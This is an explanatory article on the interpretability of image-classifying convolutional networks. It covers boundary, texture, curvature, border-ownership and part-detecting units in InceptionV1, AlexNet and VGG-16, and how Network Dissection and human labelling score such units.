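| The same dog, mirrored | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Grey cat on a grey sofa with broad, faint stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Brown woollen sleeve meeting a white silk cuff | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

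One cue with a value of 4 does not activate the unit, but two such cues do. The shadow and the plain cuff no longer cause false positives, and the unit detects the cat even though brightness and colour don't change there.

In the last row, the unit mistakes part of an object for a boundary. The white cuff belongs to the same garment as the sleeve, but it produces the highest output in the table because three cues change at once. A weighted sum also cannot strictly require two cues. If the shadow were dark enough to give an edge value of 6, the unit's output would be 1. Combining cues makes errors less common but doesn't eliminate them, so we should expect the real boundary units to respond to some shadows, patterns and seams.

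Unit 314 has positive weights from high-low frequency detectors at the places and angles where its preferred shape has a boundary, and negative weights where a boundary would cut through the shape. A change in texture that cuts through the shape therefore lowers the unit's output. An outstretched arm, for example, has boundaries along its sides but none across its middle, while a row of separate bricks has boundaries in both places. A unit with only positive weights would respond to the bricks at least as strongly as to the arm. The Circuits researchers describe this use of inhibition as detecting regions that must be continuous in some direction.

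### How strong is the evidence for the boundary units?

To find out where the output of the high-low frequency detectors goes, the Circuits researchers ranked the units of mixed3b by the L2 norm of the weights connecting them to the whole family of detectors. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation. Eight of the top twenty units take part in some kind of boundary detection.

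If boundary units were equally common in the rest of the layer, there would be 192 of them among its 480 units. That many is unlikely because the layer also contains units for curves, spirals, fur, patches of colour and small heads, so the concentration is probably real. The high-low frequency detectors also contribute to units for features other than boundaries. These units respond to bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, an hourglass shape (mixed3b:365), and a difference between the texture at the centre and the texture around it (mixed3b:276).

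The weights are good evidence that unit 345 combines several cues in a way that would help to find boundaries, but weaker evidence that it responds to boundaries and little else. A large weight matters only if the input is often active. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not test how removing the texture inputs affects the boundary unit. It has tuning curves for the fifteen units of mixed3a and for the two texture groups, but not for unit 345.

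The articles that introduced the mixed3b units also give no benchmark score for them. To compute one, researchers would need photographs in which people have traced the outlines of objects, and could then measure a unit's precision and recall against those outlines. Since unit 345 responds only to vertical boundaries, a fair test would use only the vertical stretches of outline, or would test the whole family of units together against all the outlines. The test would also need some tolerance for position, because mixed3b's activation maps have 28×28 positions for a 224-pixel image, spaced 8 pixels apart.

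Testing the claim about unit 345 requires a score for that unit alone. A linear probe, a weighted sum of all the layer's units fitted to the traced outlines, could score well even if no single unit did, because it could draw on edge, colour and texture units directly and give unit 345 hardly any weight. A high probe score would show only that the layer contains the boundary information. A combination of units may also represent boundaries more cleanly than any single unit, a possibility Gorton (2024) explored by applying sparse autoencoders to the same layers.

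### The same detectors in other networks

The Circuits researchers also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Each detector is a single unit, not a combination of units chosen to imitate a detector in InceptionV1. In each network, the detectors form a family that covers all orientations, and they occur at a similar depth.

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
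|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | conv2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Depth here means a layer's position divided by the total number of layers. By this measure, the detectors in AlexNet are just before the layers treated here as the middle.

Factorising the weights in AlexNet, and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, again gave a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group with nearly symmetric spatial patterns. So the networks seem to have learned to build the detectors in the same way, as well as learning the same response. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet also had some candidate detectors, for changes from left to right, from top to bottom and from bottom to top. These candidates are weaker evidence than a complete family would be, but they count against the idea that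 the detectors arise only because ImageNet has so many sharp animals on blurred backgrounds.

High-low frequency detectors recur across networks, but the comparison covers only the texture stage, so it does not establish that the boundary units of mixed3b recur too.

### Blur and curvature tests from neuroscience

Entezari and Bair, at the University of Washington, found very similar units in AlexNet using a different method, described in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019). Some cells in V4, a middle area of the macaque visual system, respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair presented the shapes from the monkey experiments to AlexNet. They drew each of 362 stimuli (51 simple shapes in up to eight rotations) at seven levels of blur. They also searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that raised or lowered each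 unit's output most.

Entezari and Bair counted a unit as selective for blur if its highest response came at an intermediate level of blur and its average response at that level was higher than for both sharp and extremely blurred shapes. In conv2, 28 of the 256 units met this criterion. Seven met a stricter version, which required the average at that level to exceed every individual response to sharp or extremely blurred shapes. Most of the seven simply responded to blurry regions, but unit 41 responded to a blurry or blank area at the lower left next to fine texture at the upper right. The patches that suppressed it most had the opposite arrangement. Entezari and Bair call units of this kind blur-contrast boundary units.

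Their test was badly suited to finding units that compare blur between two sides. If a unit responds to blur on one side and sharpness on the other, blurring the whole shape raises one contribution and lowers the other, so the total may not rise. Unit 115 of conv2, for instance, responds most strongly to sharply focused things at the lower left against a blurred background, but any amount of blur in the test shapes tended to suppress it. They therefore looked at visualisations of all 256 conv2 units and judged by eye which ones compared blur in this way. They estimated that 36 units, or 14 per cent, mainly did this, and that another 16 did it secondarily.

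The description closely fits high-low frequency detectors, and the Circuits researchers found theirs in the same AlexNet layer, conv2. Very probably the two groups were looking at many of the same units. In InceptionV1's mixed3a, fifteen detectors make up 6 per cent of the units. The share in AlexNet is more than twice that, but this may only reflect a more generous definition, since two people judging by eye can disagree about what counts. Some of the units also respond to other properties. The patches that unit 41 prefers also tend to go from light to dark, and unit 203 prefers small red objects against a plain whitish field. Entezari and Bair note that a blank region is hard to tell from a blurred one, and that a proper test would need stimuli with boundaries defined by blur.

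Entezari and Bair found signs that deeper layers of AlexNet build on these units. Some conv3 units also responded to a contrast in blur. In conv5, unit 99 responds to a blurred region surrounded by sharp forms and is suppressed by sharp objects surrounded by blur. A layer could compute this by combining blur-contrast units arranged in a ring, although Entezari and Bair inferred this mechanism from the responses and did not trace the weights.

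An earlier study used the same shapes without blur to test whether AlexNet's units respond to the curvature of an outline. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), compared the units with V4 cells, many of which fire when an outline has a certain curvature at a certain angle from the object's centre. A cell might respond to any shape with a sharp point at the upper left, for example, whatever the rest of the shape looks like. The model that neuroscientists use for such cells multiplies two bell curves,

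exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²),

where c is the curvature at a point on the outline and a is the angle of that point. The researchers fitted the preferred values μ and the widths σ separately for each unit.

Unit 113 of conv2 responded most strongly to a sharp point at 135 degrees, the upper left. The model's predictions correlated at 0.78 with the unit's responses to the 362 shapes, so the model accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation. The highest correlation for a V4 cell was 0.76. Typical correlations were somewhat higher for units in conv2 and later layers than for V4 cells. But brain recordings are noisy, and after correction for this noise, the model fitted the typical V4 cell better than the typical unit in any layer of AlexNet.

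Two controls make chance an unlikely explanation. When each unit's responses were shuffled among the shapes, 99 per cent of the correlations fell below 0.07. In a network with random weights, only 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the trained network's best values. The architecture alone therefore produces some curvature tuning, and training adds the strongest cases.

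Pospisil and colleagues also moved the shapes within the receptive field. As the shapes moved away from the centre, conv2 units typically still responded strongly, but their preferences among the shapes changed quickly. A unit that prefers a point at the upper left in one position may prefer something else when the shapes move a few pixels, so its tuning may depend more on where an edge falls on its filter than on the object's shape. Other units in the network kept their preferences much better. A reviewer of the paper objected that this invariance is unsurprising because convolutional networks have it locally by design.

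All the shapes in this study were white on black, so their outlines were also strong brightness edges, and a unit can do very well on them without telling a boundary from a shadow. Responses to photographs are more relevant evidence. For some of the V4-like units, particularly in the middle layers, the photographs with the strongest responses looked consistent with a preference for object boundaries, though this is again a judgement by eye. Unlike the work on InceptionV1, the study measures preference for particular outline shapes, but it does not test whether the units combine several cues.

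### Which side owns the boundary?

A boundary usually belongs to only one of the two regions that meet there. When a cat hides part of a sofa, the outline between them belongs to the cat, and the sofa continues behind it. Neuroscientists call this border ownership, and some cells in the visual cortex signal it. *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex* includes recordings from one such cell in area V2. The cell responds strongly when the edge in its receptive field belongs to a square on the left, and hardly at all when the edge belongs to a square on the right. This holds for both light squares on a dark background and dark squares on a light one.

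The experiment keeps everything near the edge the same. The right-hand edge of a light square on a dark background looks exactly like the left-hand edge of a dark square on a light background. Only the rest of the square, outside the cell's receptive field, reveals which side is the object. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, applied this test to units in an artificial network. For each orientation of the square they computed an index,

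B = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the responses with the square on one side and on the other, over both contrasts. They averaged the index over orientations and compared it with the values that they got after shuffling the labels.

In neuroscience, a cell's "receptive field" usually means the region in which a stimulus can make the cell fire on its own. Here it means every pixel that can affect the unit, so two images that agree on all those pixels must give the same output. The test therefore works on a unit in mixed3b only if the rest of the square lies partly within the 91 pixels that can affect the unit, but outside the smaller central area that drives it most strongly.

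The known wiring gives little reason to expect ownership signals from unit 345. The unit adds up high-low frequency detectors for both directions, so it loses information about which side has the fine texture. That information would be useful because the sharp side is often the object. The high-low frequency detectors do keep it, but a detector that prefers fine texture on the left does not necessarily prefer objects on the left. If a smooth ball lies on grass, for example, the fine texture belongs to the background.

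Ye and colleagues review several earlier tests of artificial networks, none of which used a network trained to classify photographs. One network had learned to separate handwritten digits from the background, and another to divide scenes into regions. The second network had units that signalled border ownership, but unlike those in the brain, their signals changed with the size of the object and seemed to depend on differences inside the central receptive field.

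Ye and colleagues studied PredNet, which learns to predict the next frame of a video and has feedback from later layers to earlier ones. In three of the four stages that compute its prediction errors, 20 to 40 per cent of the units they could test signalled border ownership, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. When they trained the same network to reproduce still images, the share was no longer significant. Classifiers also learn from still images, but reproducing an image requires no knowledge of objects, so this control does not show whether training on classification would produce ownership units.

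Networks without feedback can learn to judge ownership when trained to do so. Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 on images of two overlapping rectangles, labelled by which rectangle was in front. Networks trained on outlined rectangles also did better than chance on outlined circles, but they performed at about chance on filled rectangles, so what they had learned was fairly narrow. Accuracy depended strongly on junctions, the places where the outline of the rear shape stops at the front one. Line endings, which are among the inputs of mixed3b:345, could in principle provide part of this evidence. It remains open whether networks trained only on object names also learn to judge ownership.

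A classifier may not need to represent which of the two regions at a boundary lies in front. Zipser, Yu and Olshausen, in *Figure-Ground Organization Emerges in a Deep Net with a Feedback Loop*, point out that ordinary feedforward networks recognise objects well without any explicit representation of surfaces. If they are right, a unit like 345 can help the later layers by marking where something ends, even if no unit represents which region is in front.

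## Which units respond to eyes, heads and other parts?

Units for animal parts first appear in the same layers of InceptionV1 as the boundary detectors. mixed3a already has units for eyes, and mixed3b has crude units for very small heads. The Circuits researchers sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers, through mixed3b, into families, using feature visualisations, dataset examples and the weights that connect each unit to the layers before and after it. They admit they studied the units very unevenly, devoting whole articles to a few and only a few minutes to many others. They suspect some of the families are real but call many others categories of convenience.

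### Small circles and eyes in mixed3a

The network builds its first eye units in much the same way as its small-circle units. In conv2d2, the layer before mixed3a, about a quarter of the units respond to lines, others respond to corners or tiny curves, and one responds to a very tiny circle. The small-circle units in mixed3a combine the tiny curves into a ring and also use the very tiny circle as evidence.

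Suppose a unit has five inputs, one for each of the four arcs of a ring and one for the tiny circle. Each input has a weight of 1, and the unit has a bias of −6. If each arc has a value of 2 and the tiny circle has a value of 3, a complete ring with the circle gives 8 + 3 − 6 = 5. If an eyelid hides the upper arc, the output is 3. A single curved line gives 2 − 6 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero.

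A shirt button would also give 5. To respond to eyes but not buttons, the unit would need other inputs, such as ones for a dark centre or for fur around the ring. A unit's receptive field in mixed3a is 59 pixels wide, which leaves little room for such context. An "eye unit" in this layer may therefore respond to many small round things, even if most of the photographs that activate it most strongly show eyes.

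The names of these early families can also suggest the wrong purpose. The triangle detectors in mixed3a are built from line detectors, but the Circuits researchers found that later layers often use them to detect several edges at once, or together with many other units to detect convex boundaries.

### Fur partings and very small heads in mixed3b

Some units in mixed3b respond to fur that parts along a line, like the hair on a person's head. They take their input from cruder fur units in mixed3a, which the Circuits researchers call fur precursors. The weights from these precursors vary across the window to match hairs that converge in a particular way, so a coat with all its hairs running in one direction should activate the unit less. The researchers think this family of units is probably quite specific to ImageNet, which contains many images of dogs.

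The head units in the same layer are crude and respond only to very small heads, as expected with a receptive field 91 pixels wide. A dog's head in a close-up can be larger than that.

Many other units in mixed3b have no simple description. Some seem to be early steps towards detectors of certain animal body parts, but they still respond to many other stimuli. The Circuits researchers found these units frustrating because they are too complex to describe as edges, curves or colours, but not specific enough to describe as parts. Training does not penalise units for being hard to describe. A unit that responds to legs, table edges and branches can still help a later unit detect legs if the later unit also takes input from units that respond to legs but not to furniture or trees.

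Automatic labels don't always help identify what a unit detects. Network Dissection, a method that compares each unit's strongest responses with labelled regions of pictures, matches mixed3b:372 best with cats. The Circuits researchers say the unit appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. They also think several units in this layer are probably curve, boundary or eye detectors, although Network Dissection links them weakly to whole objects that such an early layer could hardly detect. The two labels for unit 372 are compatible because cats have whiskers, and "cat" may be the closest match available if the pictures have no outlined whiskers.

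### Snouts, wheels and windows in the later layers

mixed4a follows a pooling layer, and its visualisations are much more complex than those of mixed3b. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives short labels to a few units in each layer from here on. In mixed4a they include dog eyes and birds, and in mixed4b a billiard-ball detector. There are many wheel detectors in mixed4c, along with a unit that responds to dogs only when they are on a leash. Dog snouts and snake heads follow in mixed4d, and by mixed4e many units distinguish between animal species.

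mixed4b must already contain some information about wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues describe a car unit in mixed4c that looks for windows at the top of its window and wheels at the bottom, and Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, found the same arrangement in a car unit's weights. Since the direct inputs of a mixed4c unit come from mixed4b, the wheel and window signals must be there, in single units or in combinations of them.

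The table lists the main examples with the evidence behind each description.

| Layer | Unit or family | Basis of the description |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Small circles and eyes | Visualisations, photographs and weights from conv2d2 |
| mixed3b | Fur partings | Visualisations, photographs and weights from mixed3a |
| mixed3b | Very small heads | The general survey of the layer |
| mixed3b | 372: left-oriented whiskers | Researchers' judgement, against an automatic label of "cat" |
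| mixed4a | Dog eyes | Short label |
| mixed4a | 143: dog-like fur | Diverse visualisations and photographs |
| mixed4b | Wheels and windows | Inputs of a car unit in mixed4c |
| mixed4c | Wheels; dogs on a leash | Short labels |
| mixed4d | Dog snouts; snake heads; 479: bird beaks | Short labels |
| mixed4e | Cat fur; 718: shoulders | Short labels |

A short label is weak evidence of what a unit responds to. The fur unit mixed4a:143 looked like a dog-head detector in its first visualisation, and some of these labels may be wrong in the same way.

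The curve detectors of mixed3b have been studied more than any of these part units. *Curve Detectors* examines them in detail because researchers disagree about whether networks contain meaningful features, including the eye and head detectors that several earlier papers reported.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), however, reinterprets the curve detectors as fragments of one continuous feature. Each unit responds to a narrow range of orientations, but a single learned group of directions in the layer's activations is active across all of them. Activity within the group represents the angle. The units still respond to curves, but on this account a single unit is too small to be the natural object of study.

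### How much of the image does a unit use?

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, labelled units across several layers of two networks with the AlexNet architecture. One had learned the ImageNet classes, and the other had learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and restaurants, from 2.4 million pictures in the Places dataset. Neither was trained with labels for object parts, and the scene network had no labels for objects either.

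Before identifying what a unit responded to, Zhou and colleagues determined which pixels affected its output. They selected the photographs that activated the unit most strongly from a set of about 200,000 and made around 5,000 copies of each. In each copy, they covered a different place with a random patch of 11×11 pixels, spacing the places 3 pixels apart. They then mapped the places in each photograph where the patch changed the unit's output a lot. Finally, they aligned the maps at the positions of the unit's highest output and averaged them.

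The resulting fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones. The table gives their average width in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

Here pool5 means the 256 units of conv5 after max-pooling. For the object network, the measured receptive field in this layer covers only about 13 per cent of the theoretical area. A unit that could in principle respond to a whole dog may therefore respond mainly to its head. Field sizes vary considerably between units, with a spread of about 22 pixels around the average.

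Covering small patches of an image can underestimate a unit's receptive field. If a unit responds to either of two eyes, covering just one may barely change its output, so the map will show neither as important. The maps also describe only the photographs that most strongly activate the unit.

### Asking people to name the units

Zhou and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the region where the response was high. The worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six categories:

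- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or a leg
- objects, such as a car or a person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor

To catch careless work, the task required workers to mark three images that had strongly negative scores as wrong before they could submit their answers.

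A unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fit the theme. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent, and the researchers compared the categories for those units only. In both networks, simple elements and colours were most common in pool1 and pool2, while objects and scenes became more common in conv4 and pool5. The object network had more units for object parts than the scene network, and their share was highest around conv4. It also had more units for simple elements and colours, while the scene network had more for whole objects and scenes.

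This difference makes sense if each network learns the components of whatever it has to name. Zhou and colleagues point out that objects are the parts of a scene. Finding a bed helps a network recognise a bedroom, just as finding a head or legs helps it recognise a dog. But they warn that a network could recognise a face just as well by dividing it into components other than the mouth, eyes and nose.

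High precision is much easier to achieve here than under the definition in the first section, because the measure covers only the top 60 images and the worker chooses the theme after seeing them. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reproduces the strongest images of a lamp detector from this study, with a precision of 84 per cent, which means about 50 of the 60 images fit the theme. This figure does not measure how many lamps the unit misses or how often it responds more weakly to other things.

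### Which objects get units of their own?

In pool5 of the object network, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as the body and legs. In the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Units with the same label responded to different things. Each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp, and the units for people differed in the person's scale or activity.

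Objects that help tell scenes apart were the most likely to have units that responded to them. For each object, the researchers counted how many kinds of scene it identified better than any other object. The number of pool5 units responding to an object correlated more strongly with this count (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in pictures (0.54).

In another experiment, they removed objects one at a time from correctly classified pictures, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network gave a wrong answer. The bed was among the last objects left in 87 per cent of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. The network clearly relies on beds to recognise bedrooms, but this does not show that it relies on any single unit, and neither does Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with the covered car wheel.

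Of the 256 pool5 units in the scene network, 115 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may not be fully trained, or that they may represent scenes through textures or parts instead.

### Face units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer

For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote a program that shows a whole layer's activation maps for live webcam video. They used a network nearly identical to AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet images. By moving around and holding up objects in front of the camera, they found conv5 units that responded to faces, shoulders and text.

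Unit 151 responded to faces. The nine training images that activated it most strongly all showed people, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions. It kept responding when the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings changed. ImageNet has no class for faces, although many of its pictures contain them. Yosinski and colleagues think the unit emerged because faces help the network recognize other classes.

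A live demonstration is useful for finding such a unit and trying out variations quickly, but less useful for measuring the unit's reliability. Yosinski and colleagues do not report how many faces unit 151 missed or how many other things activated it, so the evidence shows that it responds to many kinds of face, but not whether it responds to much else.

The same cat picture also strongly activated unit 111. The optimised images for that unit show cat-like fur and ears, and its top nine images are all of cats. The cat's face therefore activated both a general face unit and a more specific cat unit in the same layer.

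Other networks may divide their units differently. The blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) reports around 50 dog-related units among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-S, a relative of VGG-16, but only one that clearly detects cats. One visualisation shows a collar with a flesh-coloured blob above it where the face should be. The network may not have needed facial details, or the visualisation method may have lost them.

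Yosinski and colleagues were surprised by how often a single unit matched something recognisable, but they also found units that matched no natural part. The top nine images for unit 2 all suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in the picture of the cat. The optimised images had contained a faint hint of flowers, which was absent from the top nine photographs.

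## How closely do single units match named parts?

To measure how closely a unit matches a part, researchers need images in which every head, wheel and window is outlined, so that they can compare where the unit fires with where the parts are. Using such images, Network Dissection starts from a unit and looks for the concept that fits it best, and it finds many matches. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead started from a list of parts and looked for units that could detect each one. They found far fewer than people had expected from the early visualisations.

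### How Network Dissection labels a unit

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged several collections of labelled pictures into one called Broden. It has 1,197 concepts of six types: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The 234 parts appear in an average of 854 pictures each. Most labels mark exact pixels, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

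The method then treats each unit as if its job were to outline one of these concepts:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in the new pixels by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region.
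5. Compare the region with the pixels of each concept in turn.
6. Label the unit with the concept that matches best, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU. For unit k and concept c it is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where Mₖ(x) is the unit's region in picture x, L_c(x) is the set of pixels that belong to the concept, and the bars count pixels. If the unit's region covers 400 pixels in total, heads cover 600, and the two share 100, the IoU is 100/900, or about 0.11. The sums run over all pictures that have labels of the concept's type. Without this restriction, the method would count a unit as wrong for firing on a head that nobody had labelled.

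Bau and colleagues compare layers or networks by counting the different concepts that a layer's units match, so ten units that match dogs add only one to the count.

### What a match of 4 per cent is worth

Because the threshold fixes how much of the pictures a unit's region covers, it also limits the score. Suppose the region covers a share q of all pixels and the concept covers a share c. They can overlap by at most the smaller of the two, and together they cover at least the larger, so

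IoU ≤ min(q, c) / max(q, c).

A later version of the method sets each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 1 per cent of positions. A unit then cannot score above 0.2 for a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, or above 0.1 for one that covers 0.1 per cent. A concept that covers less than 0.04 per cent can never reach the cut-off, even if the unit fires on every instance of it. With the original 0.5 per cent, the limits are 0.1 for the larger concept and 0.2 for the smaller one, so small parts could score higher.

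Small parts are also harder to match because the maps are coarse. In the last block of VGG-16, a map has 14×14 positions for a picture 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart. A region around a single high value will usually extend past the edges of an eye 8 pixels wide.

The same arithmetic shows that a unit can pass with only a loose match. The table is for a region that covers 1 per cent of the pixels.

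| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's region on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Share of the concept inside the unit's region at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 23% | 5% |
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 4% | 42% |

For a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit can pass with more than three quarters of its region outside the concept. This is still well above chance, since a region placed at random would have only 5 per cent of its area on the concept. A score of 0.04 is decent evidence that the unit and the concept are related, but it is far too low to call the unit a detector in the strict sense. Bau and colleagues say that a different cut-off changes the number of matches but not the ranking of networks.

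### Parts and objects in VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the 1 per cent version to a VGG-16 trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. They counted the concepts that units matched in each layer. The number of parts peaked in conv5_1, and the number of objects peaked two layers later.

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
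|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

We would expect this if the last layers combine parts into objects, although the number of parts hardly falls. Several concepts, including heads, had more than one unit in conv5_3.

The part counts are hard to interpret because another neural network, rather than a person, outlined the concepts in these pictures, and its own mean IoU on parts was only 28.8 per cent. A unit that detected heads perfectly would still score lower wherever that network missed a head.

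The other problem is that Bau and colleagues counted the top, bottom, left and right half of each kind of object as parts, along with ordinary parts such as heads and wheels. With 335 kinds of object, these halves could account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on their list. The bottom half of a bed is not a semantic part, and the totals of 22 and 25 do not separate such halves from ordinary parts.

A unit with a low IoU can still be useful. Unit 150 of conv5_3 had an IoU of only 9 per cent with aeroplanes, its best-matching label. Yet Bau and colleagues could use a single threshold on the unit's highest output to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

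Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to pictures with and without aeroplanes, however rare the aeroplanes are. If the unit misses 14.4 per cent of aeroplanes and fires on 14.4 per cent of other pictures, then in a set of 1,000 pictures, one from each class, it fires on about two aeroplanes and about 144 other things. The unit carries information about aeroplanes, but a picture that activates it is very unlikely to show one.

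### Other architectures and training tasks

In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. ResNet-152 matched the most concepts, followed by VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, added DenseNet-161, which came second. VGG-16 matched the most concepts relative to the number of units in the layer. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet.

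They also tested versions of AlexNet trained without class labels, on tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. These networks had many texture units and relatively few object units. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour units, as expected, since its input contained no colours. Head units appeared in both this network and the one trained on shuffled pieces. A network can therefore learn head units without class labels, although labels seem to help it learn object units in general.

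Three scene-trained AlexNets with different random starting weights had similar numbers of matches. A network trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had more texture units and fewer object units. Batch normalisation, which rescales the units' outputs during training, reduced the number of matches considerably, even though the network classified scenes slightly better. Tripling the width of conv5 to 768 units increased the number of matched concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 did not add significantly more.

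Part and object units began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, each using 256 images. Bau and colleagues found no general tendency for units to match textures first and parts later. Individual units could still change labels. For example, two conv5 units matched roads before they matched cars and aeroplanes.

Zhou and colleagues also saw units change labels when they took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their label. Unit 15's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog units became units for horses and cows. The things described by the old and new labels often shared colours or textures, so "white dog" may have been a poor description of unit 15 from the start if it responded mostly to white, fluffy texture.

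### Do the labels describe the units?

To check Network Dissection's labels, Zhou and colleagues used descriptions that workers had written for an earlier study of a scene-trained AlexNet. They kept the units whose descriptions other people had confirmed. For each unit, they showed raters 15 strongly activating patches with either the worker's description or the Network Dissection label, and asked whether it described most of the patches. Raters didn't know which of the two they were seeing.

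| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Of these, described as parts | Part units: approval of workers' labels | Part units: approval of dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 13 | 92% | 85% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 17 | 94% | 71% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 16 | 88% | 75% |

The automatic labels for parts are decent, though worse than those people wrote. No units in conv1 or conv2 had a part description, and even in conv5 only 6 per cent did. The automatic labels did less well on textures, with an approval rate of 39 per cent in conv5. For example, people thought one conv4 unit responded to windows, but the method labelled it "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method chose "crosswalk".

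This check starts from the strongest patches, so it measures whether a label fits those, and not whether the unit responds to much else.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, object that the method mislabels units in mixed3b. For example, it labels unit 372 "cat", though the unit appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. The IoU formula can give a unit this label even if the unit doesn't fire on a cat's back or tail. Suppose cats cover 5 per cent of the pixels, the unit's region covers 1 per cent, and half of that region lies on cats because that is where whiskers usually are. The IoU is then 0.5 / (1 + 5 − 0.5), or about 0.09, which is more than twice the cut-off.

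Unit 372 could not have received the right label from Broden, because Bau and colleagues dropped words like "left" and "top" when they merged labels. Broden also has no category for curves or for boundaries between objects, so the boundary detectors in mixed3b either match no concept or get the label of an object whose edges they happen to follow. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from the list. This is a serious limitation for the early middle layers, where many units respond to shapes and edges.

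In the later layers, the objection is more about false positives. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* tested the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses in three networks, two versions of InceptionV1 and a VGG-16. ImageNet photographs of buses raised the units' outputs on average, but the outputs for many other classes overlapped with those for buses. In the ImageNet-trained InceptionV1, none of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most strongly came from a bus class.

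The test somewhat understates how well the units match, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. A street scene labeled "traffic light" may well contain a bus. But this is unlikely to explain all 60 photographs.

### A test that starts from the parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested how well a unit or combination of units could detect a given part. They used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined object parts pixel by pixel. After merging some labels and leaving out very small or rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, such as the head of a cat or the wheel of a bicycle. They replaced each outline with the smallest box that contains it.

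The network was an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet images and then trained further to detect 20 kinds of object. The researchers deliberately made the test easy by using photographs from the network's own training set and showing it only the area around each object. This cropping meant that a cow-head unit's score could not drop because it responded to a bucket in the background.

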